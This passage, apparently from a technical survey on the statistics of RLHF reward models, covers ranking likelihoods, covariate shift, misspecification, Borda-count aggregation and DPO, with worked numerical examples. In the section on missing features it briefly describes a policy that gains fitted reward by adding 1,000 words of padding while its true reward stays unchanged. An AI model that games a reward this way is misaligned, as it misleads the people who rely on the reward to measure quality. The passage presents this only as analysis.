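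One can work out the size of the effect when all K responses have the same true reward. A response's gradient in the split loss is then its number of wins minus (K − 1)/2. Its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to K, so the gradient has variance (K² − 1)/12. This is (K + 1)/3 times the variance from K − 1 independent comparisons, which is (K − 1)/4. For K = 9, the ratio is 3.3. A similar calculation for the full-ranking likelihood shows that one ranking gives as much information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent comparisons.

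| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent independent comparisons, split | Equivalent independent comparisons, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting rankings into pairs raises the variance by 6% to 14% across the ranking sizes InstructGPT used, at least when the responses are of equal quality. Treating the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as independent is a much larger mistake, because it makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8.

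Simulations by Zhu and colleagues agree with the direction of this result. They drew three-dimensional features and parameters from a Gaussian distribution and compared the two estimators for K = 4 and K = 9. Both converged, but the full-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and the gap was larger at K = 9. Their finite-sample error bound for the full-ranking estimate, however, has an extra factor of K², which they attribute to a loose analysis.

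Splitting rankings into pairs may still be worth the 14% higher variance, because it needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right. The full likelihood also depends on people building a ranking from the top down in the way Plackett–Luce assumes.

### Convergence rates for neural networks

A linear reward has d unknown numbers. When the reward is an unknown smooth function of the embedding, there is much more to estimate. Sun and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, with the logarithm capped so that a single confident mistake can't make it infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, their bound falls in proportion to

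n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

Here β measures smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives of the reward are bounded) and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely comparisons have nearly certain outcomes. The error in reward differences falls with the square root of this quantity. Besides the fixed embedding and near-optimal training loss already described, the proof requires a sparse network that has bounded weights and grows with n at a prescribed rate.

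The bound shrinks very slowly when the embedding dimension d is large, because d appears in the exponent. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is −4/14, so halving the bound takes 11 times as much data. With d = 4,096, the exponent is about −0.001, and halving the bound would take 2^1025 (more than 10^308) times as much data. For a linear reward, the corresponding divergence falls as d/n, so doubling the data halves it. The theorem establishes that a network converges, but it can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons. A better rate might hold if the reward depended on only a few combinations of the embedding's entries, but the theorem does not assume this.

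### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of rewards matters, because any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same best response. They call a reward model order consistent if it ranks pairs correctly, and propose training for agreement with the labels, as in ordinary classification.

Labels are noisy, so a model can agree with them and still get the true order wrong. The result connecting agreement with the labels to agreement with the true order has strict conditions. It assumes that the model agrees with the labels with probability at least 1 − δε, where ε is below 0.15, and that annotators are right often enough on all but a fraction κ of pairs. The model then gets the true order right with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, the model has to match 99.75% of labels, and annotators have to be right at least 97.3%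 of the time on nearly every pair. Even then, the guaranteed probability of getting the true order right is only 75% minus κ.

Human labels are too noisy to meet the theorem's condition. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they judged independently, no scoring rule could match more than 84% of their labels, but the theorem always requires more than 85%. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real comparisons are good enough to recover the order.

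As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a single response won its comparison. They use the log-odds of winning as the reward. This method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

More than 12,000 runs compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers, using six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning) and Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Published reward models, rather than people, supplied the labels, with random errors in 5% to 38% of the labels. Each fitted model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored the choice. Classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

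This is a little surprising, because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, up to a scale factor. But maximum likelihood is only guaranteed to be efficient in the large-sample limit, and a neural network fitted to at most 40,000 noisy labels is probably not close to that limit. The experiment also measured the quality of the top-scoring response, not the error in the reward.

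The choice of pairs also mattered. When Sun and colleagues compared only the two middle-ranked of ten responses to each prompt, the resulting reward models often did no better than the base model. Pairing the best and worst responses worked much better, as the Fisher information would suggest, but selecting such pairs requires already having a reward model. Randomly chosen pairs differed in reward about as little as the middle-ranked ones. Comparing responses to different prompts helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar.

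### Models trained end to end

All of these results treat the features as fixed, although developers adjust them in practice. Sun and colleagues' experiments also kept the features fixed, training small models on stored embeddings. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters and was trained on at most 1.2 million comparisons. Many different settings of such a network give the same rewards, so its Fisher information is singular and θ̂ has no limiting normal distribution of the usual kind. Any guarantee would have to be about the rewards rather than the parameters.

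Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to rewards that are non-linear in θ, but the extended bound has an extra term proportional to the maximum curvature of the reward function, and this term doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open whether it can be removed. Their bound therefore doesn't show that more comparisons would make an end-to-end fit arbitrarily precise.

### Confidence intervals for rewards

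*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) provides confidence intervals in a simpler setting, where the model gives each item its own score and adds the effects of covariates. In simulations with 100 and 200 items, two covariates and one comparison for every pair, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Reward modelling normally compares a much smaller share of the possible pairs.

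*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets the difference in quality between two language models depend on features of the prompt. It proves that a constrained maximum likelihood estimate is asymptotically normal and derives intervals for the differences and the ranks. The numbers of models and features are fixed, and the items compared are whole models instead of individual responses. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), normality is much harder to prove when the comparison graph can have any shape, even if the set of items is fixed.

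Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) come closest to reward modelling in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They estimate the reward together with how reliably each annotator follows it. The loss is convex in each set of unknowns when the other is held fixed, but not in both together, so their algorithm alternates between the two. They obtain confidence intervals for rewards and use them to account for each score's uncertainty in best-of-N selection.

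An interval of this kind accounts for sampling error if the model is correct. Developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier fits, which breaks the independence that the standard derivation assumes. Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference as largely an open problem when collection is adaptive, prompts are uneven and annotators differ.

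## A known change of inputs when the model is correct

Developers often fit a reward model to responses from one policy and use it on responses from another. Suppose they choose the second policy before anyone collects comparisons. People then compare pairs drawn from a source distribution S, and the reward model has to perform well on pairs drawn from a target distribution T. The change from S to T is called covariate shift if a person shown a given pair would prefer the first response with the same probability under both distributions. Suppose also that the model is well-specified, so that this probability is σ(θ*·z) for some θ*.

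Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood with no correction for the shift is about as good as any method can be. But because of the shift, even the best possible method may need 50 times as many comparisons, or may fail however many it has.

### Why one parameter suits every distribution

Since θ* gives the true probability for every pair, it minimises the expected loss under any distribution of pairs, including S and T. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on covariate shift, use this argument to explain why a fit to source data can work on the target. They require the model to be correct and the source loss to have enough curvature around θ* to determine it. For a linear reward, the second requirement is that the Fisher information of the compared pairs is invertible.

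A correct model can therefore extrapolate, for example from short responses to long ones. If the model is wrong, the parameter that minimises the loss usually depends on the distribution of pairs, and the argument fails.

### The excess loss on the target

The excess loss is the expected loss of θ̂ on target pairs minus that of θ*. It equals the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, averaged over the target. Let I_S and I_T be the Fisher information per comparison at θ* under the two distributions. The target loss has zero gradient at θ*, because θ* minimises it, and its curvature there is I_T. For θ̂ close to θ*, then,

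excess loss ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I_T (θ̂ − θ*)

The error θ̂ − θ* comes from the source comparisons, so its large-sample covariance is I_S⁻¹/n. For a random vector u with mean zero and covariance C, the average of uᵀAu is Tr(AC), where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Therefore

expected excess loss ≈ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / (2n)

Without a shift, I_T = I_S, the trace is d, and the expected excess loss is d/(2n). With a shift, the trace replaces d, the number of features, in this formula. The trace is the average of p(1 − p)·zᵀI_S⁻¹z over target pairs, where zᵀI_S⁻¹z/n is the squared standard error of the reward difference. The expected excess loss is therefore large when target pairs often differ in ways that the compared pairs rarely did.

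Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turn this approximation into a theorem for finite samples. Once n passes a threshold, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

excess loss ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where c is a universal constant. The logarithm appears because the bound holds with high probability instead of on average.

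### Two features with uneven variation

Suppose that θ* = 0 for the two invented features, the number of errors and the length in hundreds of words. People then don't care about either feature, and every comparison is a coin flip. So p(1 − p) is 1/4 for every pair, and the Fisher information is a quarter of the average of z zᵀ. Assume also that the differences in the two features have mean zero and are uncorrelated.

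In the source, the difference in errors has a standard deviation of 1, but the difference in length has a standard deviation of only 0.1, or 10 words. In the target, both standard deviations are 1. Then

I_S = ¼ × diag(1, 0.01) and I_T = ¼ × diag(1, 1)

so Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101. If the source had matched the target, the trace would have been 2. Reaching the same excess loss therefore takes about 50 times as many comparisons.

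With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the weight on errors is 0.06 and that of the weight on length is 0.63. A typical fit will therefore add a spurious advantage or disadvantage of about 0.63 to a response that is 100 words longer, which turns a true probability of 50% into 65% or 35%. The expected excess loss is about 0.05 on target pairs but only 0.001 on fresh source pairs. A developer who tests the fit on held-out comparisons would measure only the loss on source pairs and would not detect the larger loss on target pairs.

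| Source standard deviations (errors, length) | Target standard deviations | Trace | Comparisons for an excess loss of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 101 | 50,500 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | infinite | no number suffices |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0.1 | 1.01 | 505 |
| 1, 0.1 for 90% of pairs; 1, 1 for 10% | 1, 1 | 10.2 | 5,100 |

If the compared responses always have equal length, the comparisons can't determine the weight on length. This matters only because the target pairs differ in length.

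A shift can also help. When the target varies less than the source, the trace falls below d. A few well-chosen comparisons can also reduce the trace substantially. In the last row of the table, letting the length vary freely in a tenth of the pairs cuts it from 101 to about 10.

### Weighting the comparisons

The fit minimises the average loss over source pairs, but the developer cares about the average loss over target pairs. A natural correction multiplies each comparison's loss by the density ratio w(z), the density of its feature difference under T divided by its density under S. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss.

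This correction makes the estimate worse when the model is correct. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) compared the large-sample KL loss of estimators that weight observations differently. Equal weights were optimal when the model was correct, and the density ratio was optimal when it was wrong. For moderate sample sizes, he proposed choosing the weight function that minimises an estimate of the expected loss.

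Equal weights are optimal because maximum likelihood is efficient. The target affects only how much each direction counts, and θ̂ has the lowest large-sample variance in every direction.

A small example shows how many more comparisons weighting can require. There is one feature, and θ* = 0. In the source, 90% of pairs have a difference of 1 and 10% have a difference of 3, and the target reverses these proportions. The unweighted trace is the ratio of the mean squared differences, 8.2/1.8, or 4.6. The density ratio is 1/9 for the small differences and 9 for the large ones, so a large difference counts 81 times as much. The variance of the weighted fit has the same sandwich form as for split rankings, and the trace is replaced by a value of 8.9. The weighted fit therefore needs almost twice as many comparisons as the unweighted fit. The weights nearly discard the small differences, which supply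 half of the source's Fisher information (0.9 × 1² against 0.1 × 3²).

In the example with errors and length, weighting would fail altogether if the differences were Gaussian. A length difference of exactly 100 words would have a density about 3 × 10²⁰ times as high in the target as in the source. The variance formula for the weighted fit would be infinite, whereas the unweighted fit would only need 50 times as many comparisons. Ge and colleagues' result on weighted likelihood requires a bound on the density ratio, but their result on ordinary maximum likelihood does not. If the ratio is bounded by b, the trace can't exceed b·d, which gives a quick check on its value.

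Weighting may also have no effect for very large models. The 2024 conference version of the paper by Ge and colleagues cites Zhai and colleagues, who showed that weighted and unweighted training give the same answer for linear models with more parameters than observations when training continues until the training error is zero.

### No estimator does much better

Shimodaira's comparison covered only weighted likelihood estimators, and it applied only in the limit of large samples. Ge and colleagues removed both restrictions with a minimax lower bound, which judges each method by its worst case over a set of possible true parameters. They take a ball of parameter values and any estimator whatsoever. For large enough n, some θ* in the ball gives that estimator an expected excess loss of at least

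Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / (50n)

The bound applies even to an estimator designed with full knowledge of S and T, so knowing in advance which responses the reward model will score can't improve the rate unless the developer uses that knowledge to choose different comparisons.

Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood is optimal up to a constant, but the constant is fairly loose. The large-sample value for maximum likelihood, Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n), is 25 times their lower bound. The classical efficiency result suggests that most of this gap comes from the proof.

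More elaborate corrections can achieve the same rate but can't improve on it by more than a constant factor. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses an estimator that combines weighting with a preliminary fit. For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, the estimator's excess loss also falls as 1/n, even if its estimates of the density ratio are inaccurate.

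The lower bound doesn't rule out gains from knowing something about θ* itself. If a developer knew that length has no effect on preferences, removing that feature would reduce the trace in the example from 101 to 1.

### The conditions of the theorem

Ge and colleagues' upper bound depends on four conditions besides a correct model.

- I_S is invertible.
- The gradient and curvature of the sample loss concentrate around their expected values, which follows if they are bounded.
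- The third derivatives of the loss are bounded, so the quadratic approximation holds near θ*.
- The sample loss has a single local minimum, which is also the global one.

For a linear reward with bounded features, the conditions on derivatives hold and the logistic loss is convex. The loss may have no minimum on some samples, but the proof shows that once n passes the threshold, it has a local minimum close to θ* with high probability. Because the loss is convex, this local minimum is also the global minimum.

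Ge and colleagues also treat phase retrieval, a model in which the outcome depends on the square of θ·z, so θ and −θ fit equally well. They obtain the same rate despite the two minima, but with a higher threshold. This result does not cover a neural network trained end to end, whose Fisher information is singular.

### Logistic regression and its threshold

The logistic example in the same paper is close to a linear reward model. The source inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and θ* has length 1. The target inputs have the same distribution, shifted by a distance r perpendicular to θ*. For example, the first response in the target might always come from a new policy that writes longer responses, where length has no effect on what people prefer.

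The average true reward difference doesn't change, since the shift is perpendicular to θ*. But θ̂ is not exactly perpendicular to the shift, so every target pair acquires the same spurious difference in score. This contributes a term of order r² to the trace, and the excess loss is at most of order

(d + r²) / n

up to the logarithm. The shift starts to dominate when r exceeds √d, the typical length of a source input. With d = 100, a shift of r = 10 doubles the bound and a shift of r = 30 multiplies it by 10.

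The rate looks reasonable, but the theorem guarantees it only when n is above a constant times N log(d/δ), with

N = d⁴ (1 + r⁶)

With d = 10 and no shift, N is 10,000. A shift of r = √10 doubles the trace but raises N to 10 million. With 4,096 features and no shift, N is about 3 × 10¹⁴. InstructGPT had at most 1.2 million comparisons, which can exceed d⁴ only if d is 33 or less, even ignoring the constant and the logarithm.

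Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight, because they derived it from a framework meant for many kinds of model. Their own result for linear regression suggests that it is far too high, since the threshold there is about d when the mean shift is small and about d³ when it is large. For high-dimensional linear regression, *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) derives the minimax rate for any given source and target. Its analysis covers least squares, ridge regression and, implicitly, gradient descent.

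Below the threshold, Zhu and colleagues' bound still gives a cruder guarantee. The squared error over the target is at most the bound's limit on the squared error over the source, multiplied by the largest ratio of target to source variance in any direction. In the example with errors and length, that ratio is 100.

### Rewards with no fixed number of parameters

The trace formula applies only when the reward is described by a finite list of weights. If the reward is an unknown smooth function, unweighted fitting can still be nearly optimal, depending on how the fit limits the function's complexity. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studied this for numerical outcomes and squared error. It compared two ways of controlling a norm that measures the function's roughness.

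Kernel ridge regression adds λ times the squared norm of the fitted function to the loss. If the density ratio is at most b and λ is chosen well, this unweighted method achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to a logarithmic factor. A constrained fit instead minimises the squared error over all functions whose norm is no larger than that of the true function. Both methods are optimal without a shift, but the constrained fit can be much worse when there is one. In one family of problems, the best possible error is of order (b/n)^(2/3), while the worst-case error of the constrained fit is at least of order b³/n². If b grows in proportion to n^(2/3), the worst-case error of the constrained fit does not shrink to zero, while the error of ridge regression still falls roughly as n^(−2/9).

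The constraint does harm because a good fit for the target has to be rougher than the true function. In the same family, the best λ is proportional to b^(−1/3), so with a density ratio of up to 1,000 the best penalty is a tenth of what it would be without a shift. If reward models behave similarly, a developer who tunes regularisation on held-out source comparisons will regularise too strongly for the target.

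When the density ratio has no upper bound but its square has a finite average under the source, Ma and colleagues do use weights, capping the largest ones. The Gaussian version of the errors-and-length example fails even this condition, although a correct linear model handles it with 50 times the data. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gave an estimator that doesn't require knowing how large the shift is. Its rate depends on the source and target through a single function that describes how well one transfers to the other.

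### Excess loss and regret

Developers want a policy whose responses have a high true reward, but the theorem bounds the excess loss on the target. With θ* = 0, every response has the same true reward, so every policy has zero regret, even though the excess loss on the target was 0.05.

A reward model can have a small average error on the target pairs and still lead a policy to a bad response. Suppose the model is accurate except on one target pair in 10,000, where it scores one response 5 above the other although the true difference is −5. The extra loss on that pair is 4.9, which adds only 0.0005 to the average. A policy that always gave the overrated response would have a regret of at least 5 on that prompt.

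The excess loss limits the regret when the learned reward is used to choose between the two responses in a target pair. The regret from choosing the wrong response is at most the error in the reward difference, so the average regret is at most the root-mean-square error. This argument applies to choices within pairs drawn from T, but not to a search through thousands of responses for the one with the highest score.

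### A target that depends on the fit

The derivation treats I_T as fixed while θ̂ varies from sample to sample, so the expected excess loss depends on θ̂ only through its covariance. If the policy was optimised against θ̂, the target distribution depends on the errors in θ̂, and this step is no longer valid.

The theorem can still apply to an optimised policy if the developer fits a second reward model to independent comparisons after the policy has finished training. The policy's responses are then a fixed target for the second model. If the developer uses that model for further optimisation, the target is no longer fixed.

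### Whether large models are nearly correct

Ge and colleagues argue that it is increasingly realistic to assume a correct model, because large models are expressive enough to represent almost any true distribution. Their theorem has no term for a model that is only approximately correct, so the argument relies on the remaining error being small on the target as well as the source.

A larger model also makes the other conditions harder to meet. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters, and the logistic threshold grows with the fourth power of that number.

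A more expressive reward function also cannot correct the Bradley–Terry formula itself. The formula makes log-odds additive, so if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, any reward function that fits both figures predicts that 69% prefer A to C. If the true share is 60%, no network that outputs one score per response can fit all three figures, whatever its size.

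## What the fit converges to when the model is wrong

The results so far assume that some θ* gives the true preference probability for every pair. If the model is misspecified, no such value exists. The maximum likelihood estimate still converges as the data grow, but its limit depends on which pairs people compare.

The fit still minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, but the divergence can no longer be zero on every pair. With p* for the true probability that a person prefers the first response, the minimiser for pairs drawn from a source distribution S is

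θ_S = the θ that minimises E_S[KL(p* ‖ σ(θ·z))]

White proved in 1982 that, under regularity conditions and if the minimiser is unique, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ_S. For a linear reward, θ_S solves

E_S[(p* − σ(θ_S·z)) z] = 0

When the model is correct, the prediction error p* − σ(θ*·z) is zero for every pair, so θ* solves the equation whatever S is. When the model is wrong, the errors are positive on some pairs and negative on others and cancel only on average, so making some pairs more common changes the solution.

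White also showed that the estimate is approximately normal around θ_S, with the same sandwich variance as for split rankings. A confidence interval based on that variance covers θ_S. Collecting more comparisons from S narrows the interval around θ_S, even if θ_S fits poorly elsewhere.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let u be the length of a response beyond some minimum, in hundreds of words. Suppose the true reward is u − u²/4, so readers like some extra length, are happiest at u = 2, and prefer the minimum length to anything beyond u = 4. The fitted reward is linear in u with slope b, and every comparison is between a response with u = 0 and one with u = 1.

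The true rewards of these two responses are 0 and 0.75, so 68% of people prefer the longer one. A slope of 0.75 reproduces this share exactly, so the average divergence is zero, and held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the error. But at u = 6 the fitted reward is 4.5, while the true reward is 6 − 9 = −3. The model predicts that 99% of people prefer the response with u = 6 to the one with u = 0, but only 5% do.

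With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the slope is 0.07. If the estimate is 0.75, the 95% interval for the reward at u = 6 runs from 3.7 to 5.3. A million comparisons would shrink it to about 4.47 to 4.53.

Other comparisons give other slopes:

| Compared pairs | Limiting slope | Fitted reward at u = 1 (true value 0.75) | Fitted reward at u = 6 (true value −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 against 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
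| 90% 0 against 1, 10% 0 against 6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.6 |
| Half of each | −0.38 | −0.38 | −2.3 |
| All 0 against 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −3 |

A tenth of the pairs is enough to reverse the sign of the slope, because a long response multiplies any error in b by six. No slope is right for both kinds of pair, so adding a few long responses makes the model score long responses more accurately and short ones less accurately.

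Adding u² as a second feature would make the model correct, but the original comparisons would not identify the two weights. Both u and u² differ by 1 in every pair, so any two weights that sum to 0.75 fit equally well. The developer would still need comparisons at other lengths to identify them.

### Missing features

A reward model can also leave out something that readers care about. Suppose each error lowers the true reward by 1 and length doesn't affect it, but the model can measure only length. In the compared responses, careful writing is longer and more accurate, with one fewer error for every extra 200 words. The fitted weight on length is then +0.5 per 100 words. A policy that adds 1,000 words of padding to a response without changing the number of errors gains 5 in fitted reward and nothing in true reward.

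The probability of a preference given only the length of the text has changed here, even though its probability given the whole text has not. So whether a change of inputs counts as covariate shift depends on what the inputs include.

A missing feature biases the fitted rewards even when it's unrelated to the features in the model. Suppose the measured features give the first response a reward 1 higher than the second, and an unmeasured feature adds +2 or −2 to that difference with equal probability. The share of people who prefer the first response is the average of σ(3) and σ(−1), or 61%, so the fitted difference is 0.45. If people had given numerical scores instead, least squares would have recovered the average difference of 1.

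### The wrong noise curve

Even if the reward is exactly linear in the features, the fit can fail when people's mistakes don't follow the logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without a correction for this, a true reward difference of 1 is fitted as 0.89, and a true difference of 5 as 2.8. The fitted difference for a single pair can't exceed about 2.9, because the better response wins at most 95% of the time.

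This compression can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose that each unit of accuracy or clarity adds 1 to the true reward. Some compared pairs differ only by one unit of accuracy, and the others differ only by five units of clarity. The fitted weights are 0.89 for accuracy and 0.56 for clarity. A rewrite that gains 1.2 units of clarity and loses one unit of accuracy raises the true reward by 0.2 but lowers the fitted reward by 0.2.

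The slope of the curve can vary too. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that one annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Fitting a single slope would exaggerate reward differences on the prompts where the annotator is more reliable, relative to those on the other prompts.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Giving each response a single score puts the responses in a single order, but majority preferences can form a cycle. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classical example, the Condorcet paradox. In it, a third of people rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, another third rank them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the rest rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Two-thirds of people then prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁.

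If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal by symmetry, and the model predicts 50% for every pair where the true share is 67%. If people compare only y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃, the model fits both pairs exactly, with a score difference of ln 2 in each. It then predicts that 80% prefer y₁ to y₃, but only 33% do. Which response gets the highest score depends on which pair is left out.

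Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This depends on a probabilistic model of how labellers rank responses, so it doesn't show how common cycles are in real preference data.

### Raters who disagree

Most datasets pool the judgements of many people. Suppose that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. For 30% of raters, response A is better than B by 4, and for the other 70% it is worse by 1. The average difference is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5, in favour of A. The share of judgements that favour A is

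0.3 σ(4) + 0.7 σ(−1) = 0.295 + 0.188 = 0.483

so the fitted difference is ln(0.483/0.517) = −0.07, in favour of B.

The signs differ because the logistic curve flattens at large margins. The minority already chooses A 98% of the time, so a stronger preference could hardly change its votes. Even an infinite margin would raise A's share of all votes only to 48.8%.

It is somewhat unclear whether −0.07 is a mistake. If everyone voted according to their own ranking, B would win by 70 to 30. A margin of 4 also doesn't prove the minority cares more, since very consistent raters would show the same margin. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem. They list an average utility, a utility for each subgroup, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate as candidates.

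Whatever the target, pooled judgements generally don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. For example, if the minority prefers B to a third response, C, by another 4, and the majority prefers C to B by another 1, a model fitted to the pairs A–B and B–C predicts that 47% of judgements favour A over C. The true share is 38%.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the rater's identity, facts only the rater can see, random lapses of judgement, and the rater's instructions. For example, Anthropic's dataset combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both does not include which criterion the rater applied.

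When preferences depend on hidden context, such as who the rater is, maximum likelihood gives one response a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The Borda count, which comes from a voting rule, is a response's average probability of winning against the other responses, with the rater and any other hidden context drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a score fitted independently for each response, with a small penalty on squared scores so that the loss has a minimum.

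The reason is short. Leaving out the penalty, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score of response a is zero when

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where b runs over the other responses. Add ½ to both sides, for a comparison of a with itself. The left-hand side is now the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a larger total on the right means a higher score.

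A Borda winner can lose to another response by majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other head to head. But A's Borda count is 0.6, while B's is 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1. The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A.

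Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the same example, if the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda count of B would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

The paper's example is an assistant for college applicants, trained on feedback from its customers, of whom perhaps 80% have high incomes. Most customers would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grants less, which is a small benefit to most customers and a serious loss to the rest. A least-squares fit to numerical ratings would instead converge to the average utility, which can reflect the size of that loss, but the ratings would have to be comparable between people.

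Developers rarely draw pairs uniformly from all responses. If both responses are independent draws from a policy π, the derivation above weights each opponent b by its probability under π. Free scores then rank responses by their chance of beating a random response from π, so the ranking can change when the policy does. In the Condorcet cycle, if the policy mostly produces y₂, the fit gives y₁ the top score. Once training has made y₁ the most common response, refitting to new pairs would give y₃ the top score.

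### Whether the Borda count is a problem

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes the Borda result as evidence that preference training is a collective decision rule with known faults, including the failure to select Condorcet winners. It also notes that the analogy with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of related responses and changes as developers collect data.

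Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating such basic requirements, because most datasets contain at most one label per pair, so each recorded preference is 0 or 1. They show that a reward model fitted to such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. For pairs labelled by several people, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels with the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the 60–40 example, majority labels would put A first.

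The Borda derivation makes this plausible when every pair has a label. With labels of 0 and 1, the Borda count is the share of opponents beaten, so a response that beats them all has the largest possible count. However, the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels may not be the Condorcet winner in the population. If 60% of people prefer a response to each of nine others, it wins all nine comparisons only about 1% of the time when each is decided by a single independent judgement.

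Majority labels discard the size of a preference, since a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split get the same label. The KL-penalised optimum depends on that size. Xiao and colleagues themselves argue that a language model should produce a suitable distribution of responses as well as a winner. By their criteria, standard RLHF preserves preference ratios when a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences, but it does not treat subgroups fairly when no such model can.

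### Separate reward models and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is also a maximum likelihood fit. It uses τ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] as the reward, so the family of policies determines the family of rewards. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training when either family is too small. They assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and human preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They judge each method by the true reward of its policy minus the KL penalty.

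| Reward family contains the true reward | Policy family contains the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the family; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training can do worse |
| No | No, and both families imply the same rewards | The methods are equal |
| No | No, and one family is larger | Either method can win |

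In the second row, DPO converges to the policy in the family whose implied preferences are closest to the true ones on pairs drawn from the reference policy. This policy does not necessarily have the highest penalised reward in the family. Two-stage training recovers the true reward and then searches the family for the policy that maximises it. In the third row, two-stage training does worse because it optimises the wrong reward.

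Collecting new pairs from the current policy during training changes the comparison distribution, and therefore what the fit converges to. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this online form of DPO beats both other methods when the reward and policy families are wrong in the same way. They also construct a case in which the reward family is correct but online DPO can't make up for a weak policy family.

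Shi and colleagues tested these cases by training a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on a safety dataset, using a published reward model in place of people. They weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. The results agreed with the theory when only one family was weak. When both were weak, the methods performed differently, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

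It isn't clear which row describes real systems. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had six billion, which suggests that the reward family is smaller. But Shi and colleagues argue that a reward is often a simpler function than the policy that optimises it. In an example where only k of d features matter and both families are correct, they show that a practical estimator of the reward has an error of at most order √(k log d / n), up to logarithmic factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. The second expression is smaller for very large n, so the result favours a separate reward model only when data are limited. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the two expressions are equal at about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

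### Weighting the fit towards the target

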